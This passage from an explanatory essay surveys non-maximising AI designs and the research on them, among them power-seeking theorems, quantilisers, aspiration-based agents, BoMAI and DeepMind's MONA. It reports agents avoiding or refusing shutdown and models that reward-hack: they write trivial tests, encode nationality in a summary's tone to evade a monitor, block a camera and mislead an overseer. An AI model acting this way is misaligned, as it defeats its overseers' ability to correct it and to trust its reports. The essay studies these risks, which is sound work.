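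The case for action preferences weakens as AI approaches superintelligence. An unrestricted system might do damage before anyone had trained a safer imitation of it. Judging whether an action breaks a rule gets harder once a system can deceive its judges, and even responsible people will be tempted to give AI systems broad tasks and the authority to carry them out. A system that redesigns itself might also discard rules it doesn't treat as part of its real goals. Action preferences therefore look most useful in the early stages, when systems with them could be reliable advisers to people who want to pause at roughly human-level AI. If nobody pauses, the argument that non-maximisers only postpone the risk applies quite well to this design.

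### Goals without maximising

Grace distinguishes two senses of "goal-directed". Economic demand may favour systems that are loosely goal-directed, but a drive to control everything follows from the much stricter sense, in which an agent always maximises. She calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a "pseudo-agent". Since perfect maximisation is intractable, every goal-directed machine anyone could build is a pseudo-agent, and they differ in degree. A plain thermostat is near one end of the range. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows, and a system much further along might keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

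Many useful systems could be more like a thermostat than a maximiser. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y", such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy, but it would not find strange new ways to tidy, and it would probably fail in an unfamiliar building. It would also have no pressure to become more coherent, because none of its rules would lead it to think about changing them.

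Businesses have an incentive to build systems closer to full maximisers, since a system that turns an objective into a plan saves them from planning. Grace, like Shah, thinks the risk of harm gives them an incentive not to. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace expects the most profitable systems to fall short of full maximising, though they will probably still be more agentic than is good for society. In such an economy, an AI system working for Walmart would forecast sales and plan strategy, but it wouldn't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

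This plausibly describes ordinary commerce, though employers can dismiss a rule-breaker and may not be able to dismiss a superintelligence. No theorem rules it out. The version of premise 2 in which maximisers displace everything else has to rest on competition, careless training or deliberate choice, and the strength of each is uncertain.

### Danger without maximising

The weakness of the coherence argument would be more reassuring if only maximisers were dangerous. Consider a very capable agent whose aim is to fill as much of the universe as it can reach with granite spheres. It could depart from strict maximising in any of these ways:

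- It has all the biases that people have.
- It breaks the axioms in cases that are rare or unimportant.
- It works on spheres for one second in every five and spends the other four making sure that nobody turns it off.
- It refuses to send its motors any command whose hash, a sort of digital fingerprint, begins with 123.
- It has five goals, only one of which concerns results in the world.
- Its goal changes with the cosmic rays it detects, but it never lets people change it.

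None of these agents is a maximiser, but people would have reason to fear all of them, because each can still act effectively, has a use for almost any amount of matter, and has no goal that protects people. The rule about hashes, like the rule against illegal trades, forbids certain actions whatever the benefit. But if the hash is written in hexadecimal, as is usual, the rule excludes only one command in 4,096, and the agent can nearly always find another command that has the same effect. Whether a departure from maximising makes an agent safer depends on what it rules out.

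Having many goals might help, because an agent with more goals is more likely to have one that includes people's welfare. But the agent might devote only a small share of its resources to that goal, or might have learned a distorted version of it.

Intelligent planning does not have to be dangerous either. Google Maps plans a route without trying to gain control of the roads, and a person decides whether to follow it. A far more general system might also make plans and leave people to carry them out. This protects people only if they can judge the plans. If they follow plans they do not understand, the system is making the decisions even though it never acts. This is one way premise 2 could come true without a maximiser.

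### Choosing an outcome at random

Suppose an agent can bring about ten different outcomes, one behind a first door and nine behind a second. It is content with any of them, so it picks one at random and walks through whichever door leads there. It takes the second door nine times in ten because nine of the ten outcomes lie behind it, even though the agent isn't maximising anything and places no value on keeping its options open. If the first door leads to shutdown and the second to continued operation, the agent will usually avoid shutdown.

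Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general result of this kind. They stress that the agent has to choose among final outcomes. Choosing an action at random is different from choosing an outcome at random, just as turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. An agent that chose a door at random would take each door half the time.

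Their main illustration is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three final outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser chooses death under the two assignments that make death worth 10 and survives under the other four. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, which here means picking at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. It always survives if death is worth 0, and it survives half the time if death is worth 5 or 10. Over the six assignments it survives two-thirds of the time on average, as often as the maximiser. An agent that seeks the lowest utility also survives under four of the six.

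Someone can redirect any of these agents by changing its settings. If an agent chooses death because death has the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli call this kind of decision-making retargetable. Suppose that for every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes, there are n rearranged settings that lead to the larger set, and that no two of the original settings share a rearranged one. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many lead to the larger set as to the smaller. With the ten outcomes behind two doors, n is 9. Turner and Tadepalli count gaining access to the larger set as seeking power, because an agent that is still running can do more than one that is not.

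Their proof covers maximisers, satisficers and quantilisers, which pick at random from the best fraction of some distribution, but it assumes rather specific forms of the last two. Its quantiliser starts from a distribution in which every option is equally likely, whereas a real one would be meant to start from a distribution of actions that people already trust. Its satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable outcome. A satisficer that always looked behind the first door first, and stopped there if it found something acceptable, would behave differently. If five of the ten outcomes, picked at random, were acceptable, it would take the first door half the time, while the proof's satisficer would take it one time in ten. So the result shows that aiming lower is not enough to stop a system from avoiding shutdown, but not that every satisficer or quantiliser avoids it.

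Turner and Tadepalli expect the problem to grow with capability. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects items. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. A method that explores better can learn to stay for a key in the first room or go out for a sword in another, depending on which item earns more reward. People want training methods that work for many tasks, and the same flexibility makes a method retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli describe the extension to advanced AI in the real world as speculation.

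They also name three cases in which their results give less reason for concern. The system might be aligned, like a robot mapmaker that stays switched on because its owners want the map. Its decisions might not be retargetable, for example because it does the same thing whatever its settings. Or its settings might affect which actions it takes but not which final outcomes it brings about. They think a system of the third kind would be less useful in practice, which is a challenge to anyone who hopes to build capable systems with preferences over actions.

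### From theorems to real systems

We can infer little about a particular system from a theorem about most settings unless the system's settings are a fair sample. Thorstad makes this objection to an earlier theorem about maximisers by Turner and other colleagues, and he thinks many of his remarks apply to its successors. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, far more rearrangements of the numbers would make him prefer a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. He thinks a system with a decent capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable data, would likewise need at most a little luck to accept shutdown rather than harm people.

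He also objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep for ever. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it and never leaving. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to disarm dangerous systems. But if a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so alike, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. The example with the doors has the same weakness, since somebody could describe the one outcome behind the first door as nine slightly different ones.

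Thorstad's point about robbing a bank applies here too, since an agent might want to keep its options open but not be willing to cause a catastrophe to do so. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

These objections most weaken the claim that real AI systems will probably seek power, because training does not choose goals at random and a list of possible outcomes does not justify a probability of nine in ten. They do less to weaken the more relevant claim that an agent does not become safe merely because it stops maximising. Thorstad's own reason for optimism is what a system learns to value, and that applies to maximisers and non-maximisers alike. Premise 1 is therefore most secure for designs that change what a system values or which options it considers,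 and least secure for designs that only make it try less hard.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly answers Gallow's paper and earlier work by Thorstad with a more general model. In the model, an agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events, and its utility function is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome and rules none out. Tarsney finds that power, on several definitions, helps with most of the goals that such a draw could produce. But he also proves that neither power nor any other generally useful goal can rank all the options an agent might face. If one option leads to great wealth and another to great scientific knowledge, for example, it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. In such cases, knowing that power is generally useful doesn't help predict the agent's choice. Tarsney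 argues that prediction gets easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would let it achieve almost any goal it might have.

The random draw represents complete ignorance of the agent's goals, so his results do not address Thorstad's point that training makes some goals much likelier than others. Tarsney is unsure whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to train out of AI systems. He is also sceptical of the argument that highly optimised agents must maximise expected utility, but he assumes that the agent does, so his results cannot show that non-maximisers would seek power.

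If the prospect of near-absolute power is what makes power-seeking predictable, a system might behave well for years during a slow takeoff while it had no way to gain such power. Its record would give people only weak evidence about what it, or a more capable successor with the same goals, would do once it could.

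## Agents that aim for enough rather than the most

Even if nobody can give an AI system exactly the right goal, its designers may be able to limit the damage by changing how far it pursues the goal it has. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a reason to expect this to help. An AI system works towards a score that only approximates what its developers want, so each plan's score is its true value plus some error. Among ordinary plans, a higher score usually means a better plan, but a plan can also get an extremely high score because the score is badly wrong. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, searching harder for a high score eventually makes the results worse. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when this will start to happen, and they want a limit on how far developers optimise AI systems in training. Satisficers,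 quantilisers and aspiration-based agents have a limit built into how they choose plans.

### Satisficers

A satisficer's standard for "good enough" is usually a certain level of expected utility. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its target is an expected utility of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten clips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't make more clips or keep counting the ones it has.

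A maximiser with a bounded utility function behaves differently. Suppose its utility equals the number of clips, up to a maximum of nine.

| Plan | Satisficer's expected utility | Bounded maximiser's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| Ten million clips with probability one in a million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.000009 |

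The bounded maximiser picks the nine certain clips. In practice it can never be completely certain of them, so it has the same reason to keep checking as Bostrom's agent with its 32 clips. The satisficer has no such reason, but it also accepts the lottery in the last row, which almost always yields nothing.

A satisficing agent doesn't need to keep pursuing its goal once it has reached its target. If the target is easy, the agent doesn't have to take over anything to reach it, and may do better with a modest plan that provokes no opposition. But an agent with a harder target, such as making several trillion paperclips, might still find people in its way.

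### How a satisficer could become a maximiser

Armstrong's worry concerns a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. It needs a plan with an expected utility of at least nine, and such a plan may take a lot of working out. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser of paperclips and leave the planning to the maximiser. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes settles for less, so

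E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

If a satisficer could reach its target by its own efforts, a maximiser could too, so rewriting itself as a maximiser is an acceptable plan for the satisficer. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser. Where rewriting is easy, it may be the easiest acceptable plan. Armstrong concludes that unless programmers manage to forbid every variant of this rewrite, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

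The inequality shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title of his post. An agent whose ordinary plan already meets its target has no reason to look further. But a commenter described a case in which the ordinary plan falls short. Sally the satisficer is on a game show, with a target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she can take nine clips or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected utility before the toss is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected utility to (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so she would meet her target by becoming a maximiser.

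Sally could also get to nine with a much smaller change, though. She could adopt a rule to refuse the first prize on this one show, or choose her whole strategy before the toss. Armstrong thinks that a satisficer that plans whole strategies would act like a maximiser in many situations anyway, and that one that doubted it could plan them all might become a maximiser as a precaution. This is plausible when the target is hard to reach and planning takes a lot of effort, which is also true of the tasks for which people most want capable AI.

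Preventing an agent from editing its own code does not solve the problem, because the agent can build a maximiser instead. Some commenters on Armstrong's post raised this possibility. A satisficer might make a machine that gathers resources, receive its nine clips and stop, while the machine carries on unsupervised. Even a machine that is not a maximiser, such as a simple clip factory that copies itself, would be dangerous enough. Premise 2 of the postponement argument could then come true quickly, without any developer replacing the satisficer for commercial reasons, because the satisficer would already have made its own successor.

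### Does the argument depend on the definition?

Armstrong concluded that satisficers tend to become maximisers, but one commenter objected that he had built this conclusion into his definition. Armstrong gives the satisficer the same utility function as a clip maximiser and adds a separate target, so the agent would still gain utility from more clips after meeting the target. If its utility function instead assigned 1 to every outcome that meets the target and 0 to every other outcome, it would gain nothing from extra clips. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser.

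One of the commenter's suggestions, an agent that wants the expected number of clips to lie between 8 and 11, is harder to dismiss. This agent would avoid turning itself into a clip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many clips. Armstrong called it just another maximiser with a bounded utility function, but a utility function assigns numbers to individual outcomes, while this agent's goal concerns an average over possible outcomes. He later studied agents of this kind himself.

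By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the real problem with satisficers was that a target leaves most of their behaviour undefined. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent would meet its target if it pressed the button and did nothing else. It would also meet the target if it first wrote a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction, sent out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, or turned itself into a maximiser of some unrelated quantity that still led it to press the button.

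A satisficer would not necessarily do the minimum required, although people tend to imagine that it would. Its target doesn't define the minimum, so designers have to define it and add it. Telling the agent to finish as fast as possible would make it a maximiser of speed. A better rule for choosing among acceptable plans may exist, but the safety would then come from that rule rather than from the target.

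### Aiming for a range

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considers agents that maximise f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f is a function that rises in some places and falls in others. For a satisficer, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the target and stays there, so maximising E(U) is always allowed. If f is 1 only when E(U) is between 4 and 6, maximising E(U) can push it out of that range.

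His example has three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. Always taking the larger gives an expected utility of (5 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 8.3, which is too much, while always taking the smaller gives about 1.7, which is too little. But the agent gets exactly 5 on average if it takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices are circular, like those of the fruit trader in the money pump, so they don't maximise any utility function over the three actions.

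This design is a good counterexample to the claim that almost every agent able to modify itself will become a maximiser, but it doesn't show that such agents stay as their designers made them. In a comment, Armstrong describes the design as highly unstable and says it will usually turn itself into something else very fast.

The range also fails to exclude extreme plans. Suppose expected utility has to lie between 0.8 and 1, and an extreme plan would secure a utility of 1. The agent can follow that plan with probability 0.9 and otherwise do something useless, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. Armstrong admits that this makes the design no real improvement on a satisficer. Such agents can even have a reason to avoid information. An agent that has to keep its confidence in a claim between 40 and 60 per cent does better not to watch a video that would settle the matter.

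### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers while she was a research fellow at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantiliser works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution γ over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ.
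4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in γ.

If q is 1, the quantiliser just imitates the trusted distribution. As q gets smaller, it comes closer to a maximiser that chooses only among actions people might take. When q is 0.01, a program can approximate the method by drawing 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, ranking them and picking one of the best ten at random.

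Taylor's main theorem limits the harm. Let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which is never negative. The quantiliser takes a fraction q of the original probability and scales it up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If P(a) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses a, then

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

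Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 10 times when q is 0.1 and 100 times when q is 0.01.

The theorem holds even if nobody knows what the harms are, so it partly answers the problem that Maier and colleagues describe. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee does better by the agent's own utility function, because a method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. A comment on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work. If people can specify a policy they know to be safe, and know nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative, they might as well use something like a quantiliser.

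There is also less reason to worry that a quantiliser will build a maximiser than that a satisficer will. A satisficer might do so because handing a task to a maximiser is a good way to reach a target, but it isn't necessarily a good way to imitate the best 1 per cent of what people do. If people would very rarely hand a task to a maximiser, a quantiliser imitating that 1 per cent will do it at most 100 times as often as people would. This protection weakens if the trusted distribution comes from a world in which engineers routinely hand their work to powerful AI agents, because delegating to a maximiser may be ordinary there.

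### Many small risks

The theorem limits the risk of each choice, and a useful system makes many choices. Suppose one trusted action in a million is catastrophic and q is 0.01. The risk per choice is then at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the quantiliser makes 10,000 independent choices at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

A maximiser might take the catastrophic action at once, if it scored best. The quantiliser will probably only postpone it, and the length of the delay depends on how often it chooses. At one choice a day, 10,000 choices take about 27 years, and at one a minute they take about a week.

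The 63 per cent figure is a worst case, in which every catastrophic action is among the top 1 per cent. That assumption is fair if seizing resources scores well, as in the paperclip story. If catastrophic actions were spread evenly through the ranking, the quantiliser would be no more dangerous than the people it imitates, who would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over 10,000 choices. But to guarantee a total risk that low in the worst case, q would have to be 1, and the quantiliser would then perform no better than those people. Limiting how long the system runs would cap the number of choices. People could also use the early years to find catastrophic actions and remove them from γ, which would lower the risk per choice.

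Harm can also come from combinations of choices that are harmless one at a time. For example, a system might buy or sell a single share every minute. Its trusted distribution is a coin toss and q is 0.5, so it always takes the action with the higher expected utility. No trade is more than twice as likely as it would be with a coin. But suppose another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the record as a program once it has a million digits. The system could then write out the code of a dangerous AI if doing so raised its expected utility, although a million coin tosses would practically never produce that code.

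The trading system would be safer if it ranked whole sequences of a million trades and applied q only once, because no sequence would then be more than twice as likely as under coin flips. However, there are far too many possible sequences to examine, and a random sequence from the better half would earn only slightly more than coin flips would. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilisers behave poorly. It also lists distributions in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The harm of the trusted distribution is then already large, so a limit of 1/q times that harm gives little protection.

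*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation for the advantage it gives. Finding an action in the top 1 per cent takes about 100 draws, and finding one in the top millionth takes about a million. Someone might try to reduce the computation by using one quantiliser's behaviour as the trusted distribution for the next. With the same utility function, six rounds at q = 0.1 amount to a single round at q = 0.000001, and the limit on harm rises to a million times the harm from the people whose behaviour was sampled in the first round. So quantilisers are safest when they are close to human ability, and the limit on harm weakens with each step beyond it.

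The guarantee for quantilizers also needs a trustworthy distribution. *When to use quantilization* suggests that a teacher's own behaviour might provide one. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures when specifying a goal, but can be expected to include the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for familiar tasks, but is less reassuring for tasks that no person has ever done.

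How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to an author's reply on Forethought's newsletter. The closest method in ordinary use is a penalty that developers apply when training language models on people's ratings, to discourage a model from moving far from its original version. The penalty depends on the average size of the change, so it is looser than Taylor's limit. An action's probability can rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand with hardly any penalty, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise it to one in ten million at most.

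### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents whose goals are constraints, or "aspirations". The simplest aspiration is a value that some quantity should have on average, so the agent has no reason to aim higher. The project's *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction* motivates this approach by arguing that people have never agreed on universal values and, even if they did, might not be able to write them down as a function that is safe to maximise.

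The follow-up post, *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm*, uses the example of a household robot that shops for apples every week. The robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average, and the differences even out over the weeks. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two.

| Action | What happens | Average number of apples it allows |
|---|---|---|
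| Walk | The robot reaches the market | 3 to 6 |
| Use public transport | It reaches the market with probability 2/3, otherwise it is too late | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | It gets no apples | 0 |

The robot can reach its target by mixing an action that gives too much with one that gives too little. If it walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

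The robot can also use public transport, since its target of 2.5 apples lies within that option's range of 2 to 4. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it arrives too late, the new target is 0. At the market, it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4, which gives 3.75 apples on average. Since it reaches the market in time with probability 2/3, the overall average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

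The proof that this always works goes backwards from the last step. At the end, there is nothing left to gain, so the target is met trivially. At each earlier step, the agent chooses its probabilities so that the average of the later targets equals the current one. The guarantee holds if the original target is within reach and the agent's model of the world is correct.

Meeting a target on average doesn't make an agent safe. The same post gives the example of an agent that has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature matches the target. Armstrong found the same fault in his agents that aim for a range. SatisfIA's algorithm is meant to avoid this by choosing intermediate actions where possible, but the proof guarantees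 only that the average meets the target.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once. The target is a set of acceptable combinations, such as any ten apples and oranges that cost no more than one euro each. The algorithm calculates the average results of a few reference policies to find out what is still possible. With two quantities, it uses three policies, whose average results form the corners of a triangle. Mixing these policies can achieve any point in the triangle.

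At each step, the algorithm moves a copy of the target set, for each candidate action, to where that action could reach it, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then randomises between actions so that the average stays inside the current set. It can choose one action freely and gives it as much probability as possible, while the others compensate for any drift.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the target set if the agent can reach the set and knows the probabilities, and if the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. They also prove that the computation for each step stays manageable as the number of quantities grows. They could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they tested this on random decision trees with ten steps, running 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight.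 With d quantities, the search took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. These simulations did not test whether such an agent would do less harm than a maximiser.

Because many plans usually meet the target, Dima and colleagues can add safety criteria for choosing among them. One criterion steers the agent away from positions in which it could make the world very unpredictable if it failed or chose to. Another keeps it close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. They advise against optimising these criteria strictly, since that could also have unintended consequences, and suggest only making safer actions more likely. The criteria fill the gap that Armstrong found in satisficers by guiding how the agent chooses among acceptable plans, but they also make the agent's safety depend on how good they are.

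Their algorithm can even move a satisficer further from maximising. Suppose the first target is "at least 100", which allows the highest achievable total. The target set shrinks at each step, so its upper end may drop below the highest total still possible, and the agent then avoids that maximum.

None of this prevents the agent from causing maximisation elsewhere. *Aspiration-based designs 1* acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might outsource the job to a maximiser, but treats a rule against this as outside the project's scope. Dima and colleagues mention a reverse case, in which a system that maximises some objective divides its work into subtasks and gives each one a target. The whole system could then be a maximiser even if none of its components were.

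Aspirations also protect only what people include in them. *Aspiration-based designs 2* gives the example of shopping for apples with the added condition that at least 8 billion people survive with 95 per cent probability. That condition would exclude many extreme ways of getting apples, but it would allow a future in which 8 billion people live under permanent AI control. Writing conditions that exclude every existential catastrophe is a large part of the alignment problem.

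These agents are also some way from present AI systems. SatisfIA assumes that programmers must write the core decision algorithm, so it can't rely on a single large neural network that learns how to decide. An earlier version, in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, used learning instead. It showed promise when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options with random rewards, but was weaker in harder settings.

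### A return to soft maximising

Heitzig and colleagues have since worked on soft maximisers, agents that favour actions with higher scores but don't always take the highest. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI system that makes decisions this way, using a measure of people's long-term power. This is a partial retreat from SatisfIA's earlier working hypothesis that no AI system should maximise any function of the state of the world, but it gives the agent a goal that directly opposes disempowering people. Based on mathematical analysis and a learning experiment in a small simulated world, the paper concludes that such systems might be safer than ones that maximise an ordinary reward.

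The paper also warns that the agent might manipulate what people believe, shift power from some people to others, or widen the gap in power between individual people and AI systems. It might sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), repeats these warnings but questions whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people gain power along with it. That depends partly on whether people could still do without the robot. If they couldn't, AI systems might end up in charge of the future while the measure of human power kept rising.

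As a partial remedy, both papers suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or even minimising human power. The system would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it. This addresses premise 2 more directly than a lower target or a random choice does, but an agent that sometimes refuses a pause could still take the final decision away from people. The 2025 paper calls for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments.

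## Systems limited in time, in scope or by rules

A lower target limits how much an agent tries to achieve. Designers can also limit how far ahead it looks, which tasks it does, or which actions it will take. An agent that gains nothing from what happens after tonight has no reason to make a ten-year plan to corner the world's metal supply, even if it pursues tonight's goal as hard as it can.

### An agent in a sealed room

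In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) starts from the problem that an extremely capable system of this kind, if it maximised its reward over its whole life, would do best to seize control of the reward supply and neutralise anyone who might take it back.

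Their design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), removes the benefit of doing this. A computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room.

Suppose BoMAI could write a message that would persuade the operator to found a company that later controlled the electricity supply. The operator would have to leave the room first, and by then BoMAI would already have received all the reward it tries to maximise, so the company could not add to it. BoMAI is therefore a maximiser within each episode but has no reason to seek power outside the room.

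In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions and BoMAI learns from them. The mentor steps in less often as BoMAI has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suspect that it would do far better, and might propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor knew little about cancer.

Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because the proof requires the true world to be among the models that the agent considers. The agent would therefore have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues offer the design as a pattern for practical systems. The safety result also holds only after enough learning. Until then, the agent might wrongly believe that outside events could change its current reward, which would give it a reason to influence them.

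The sealed room removes one motive for causing harm, but it doesn't make the agent's answers good. The operator has to reward a research plan before anyone has tried it, so the agent earns the most reward by writing whatever plan looks most convincing to the operator. An expert can catch most of a weak system's mistakes, but perhaps not those of a system far more capable than any expert. People who followed its advice without understanding it would be letting it decide, even though it sought no influence outside the room. Nobody can run a power grid from a room that no information leaves, so people would use other designs for many of the most important jobs.

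### Approval instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that applies a similar limit to language models. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developers would not want if they understood it. The researchers are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and people may not recognise it as part of a bad plan.

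MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the later rewards it leads to. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

ordinary score = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA score = reward now + overseer's approval

Suppose an agent can spend its first step either tampering with the sensor that measures its work or working honestly. Tampering yields a reward of 0 now and 10 later, while honest work yields 1 now and 5 later. The overseer sees no point in the tampering and gives it an approval score of 0, but gives honest work a score of 4.

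| First step | Reward now | Later reward | Ordinary score | Approval | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the sensor | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Work honestly | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Under ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and honest work 6, while under MONA honest work scores 5 and tampering 0. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the tampering, as long as nothing about it seems worth approving. But if the agent could persuade the overseer that the tampering was a clever repair worth 6 points, it would score higher than honest work under MONA too. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, at each step, a MONA agent can gain by controlling the present situation, reward and approval, for example by misleading the overseer, but not by controlling anything later.

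The researchers tested MONA on three tasks designed to encourage reward hacking. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the whole problem. The model trained this way earned more measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

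The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always indicated the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and under both ordinary training and MONA the penalties soon fell below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yet the ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a positive summary that highlighted her low debt. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary focused on how little money she had left. Across five runs, swapping nationalities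 greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not change the MONA model's score.

The third task took place in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game if it detected a box falling in, so an agent could push in both boxes only if it first used one to block the camera. MONA's agent, which looked only one step ahead, pushed in a single box as intended. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

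MONA stops working if the approval depends on actual results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the hidden signals returned. In a fourth environment, where agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training never produced the stable collusion the researchers had expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The evidence therefore comes from small tasks with known hacks, and two of those tasks are only two steps long. It shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work in a company or a laboratory, where nobody knows the hacks in advance.

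MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that contains a list of the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough to judge, and these probably have to shrink as systems become more capable. MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players but proved brilliant. An overseer who did not understand such a move would not have approved it. MONA would lose no performance if the approval came from a perfect judge, and it would do at least as well as an expert if the approval came from a good estimate of how that expert would do from each position. Because present risks are limited, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

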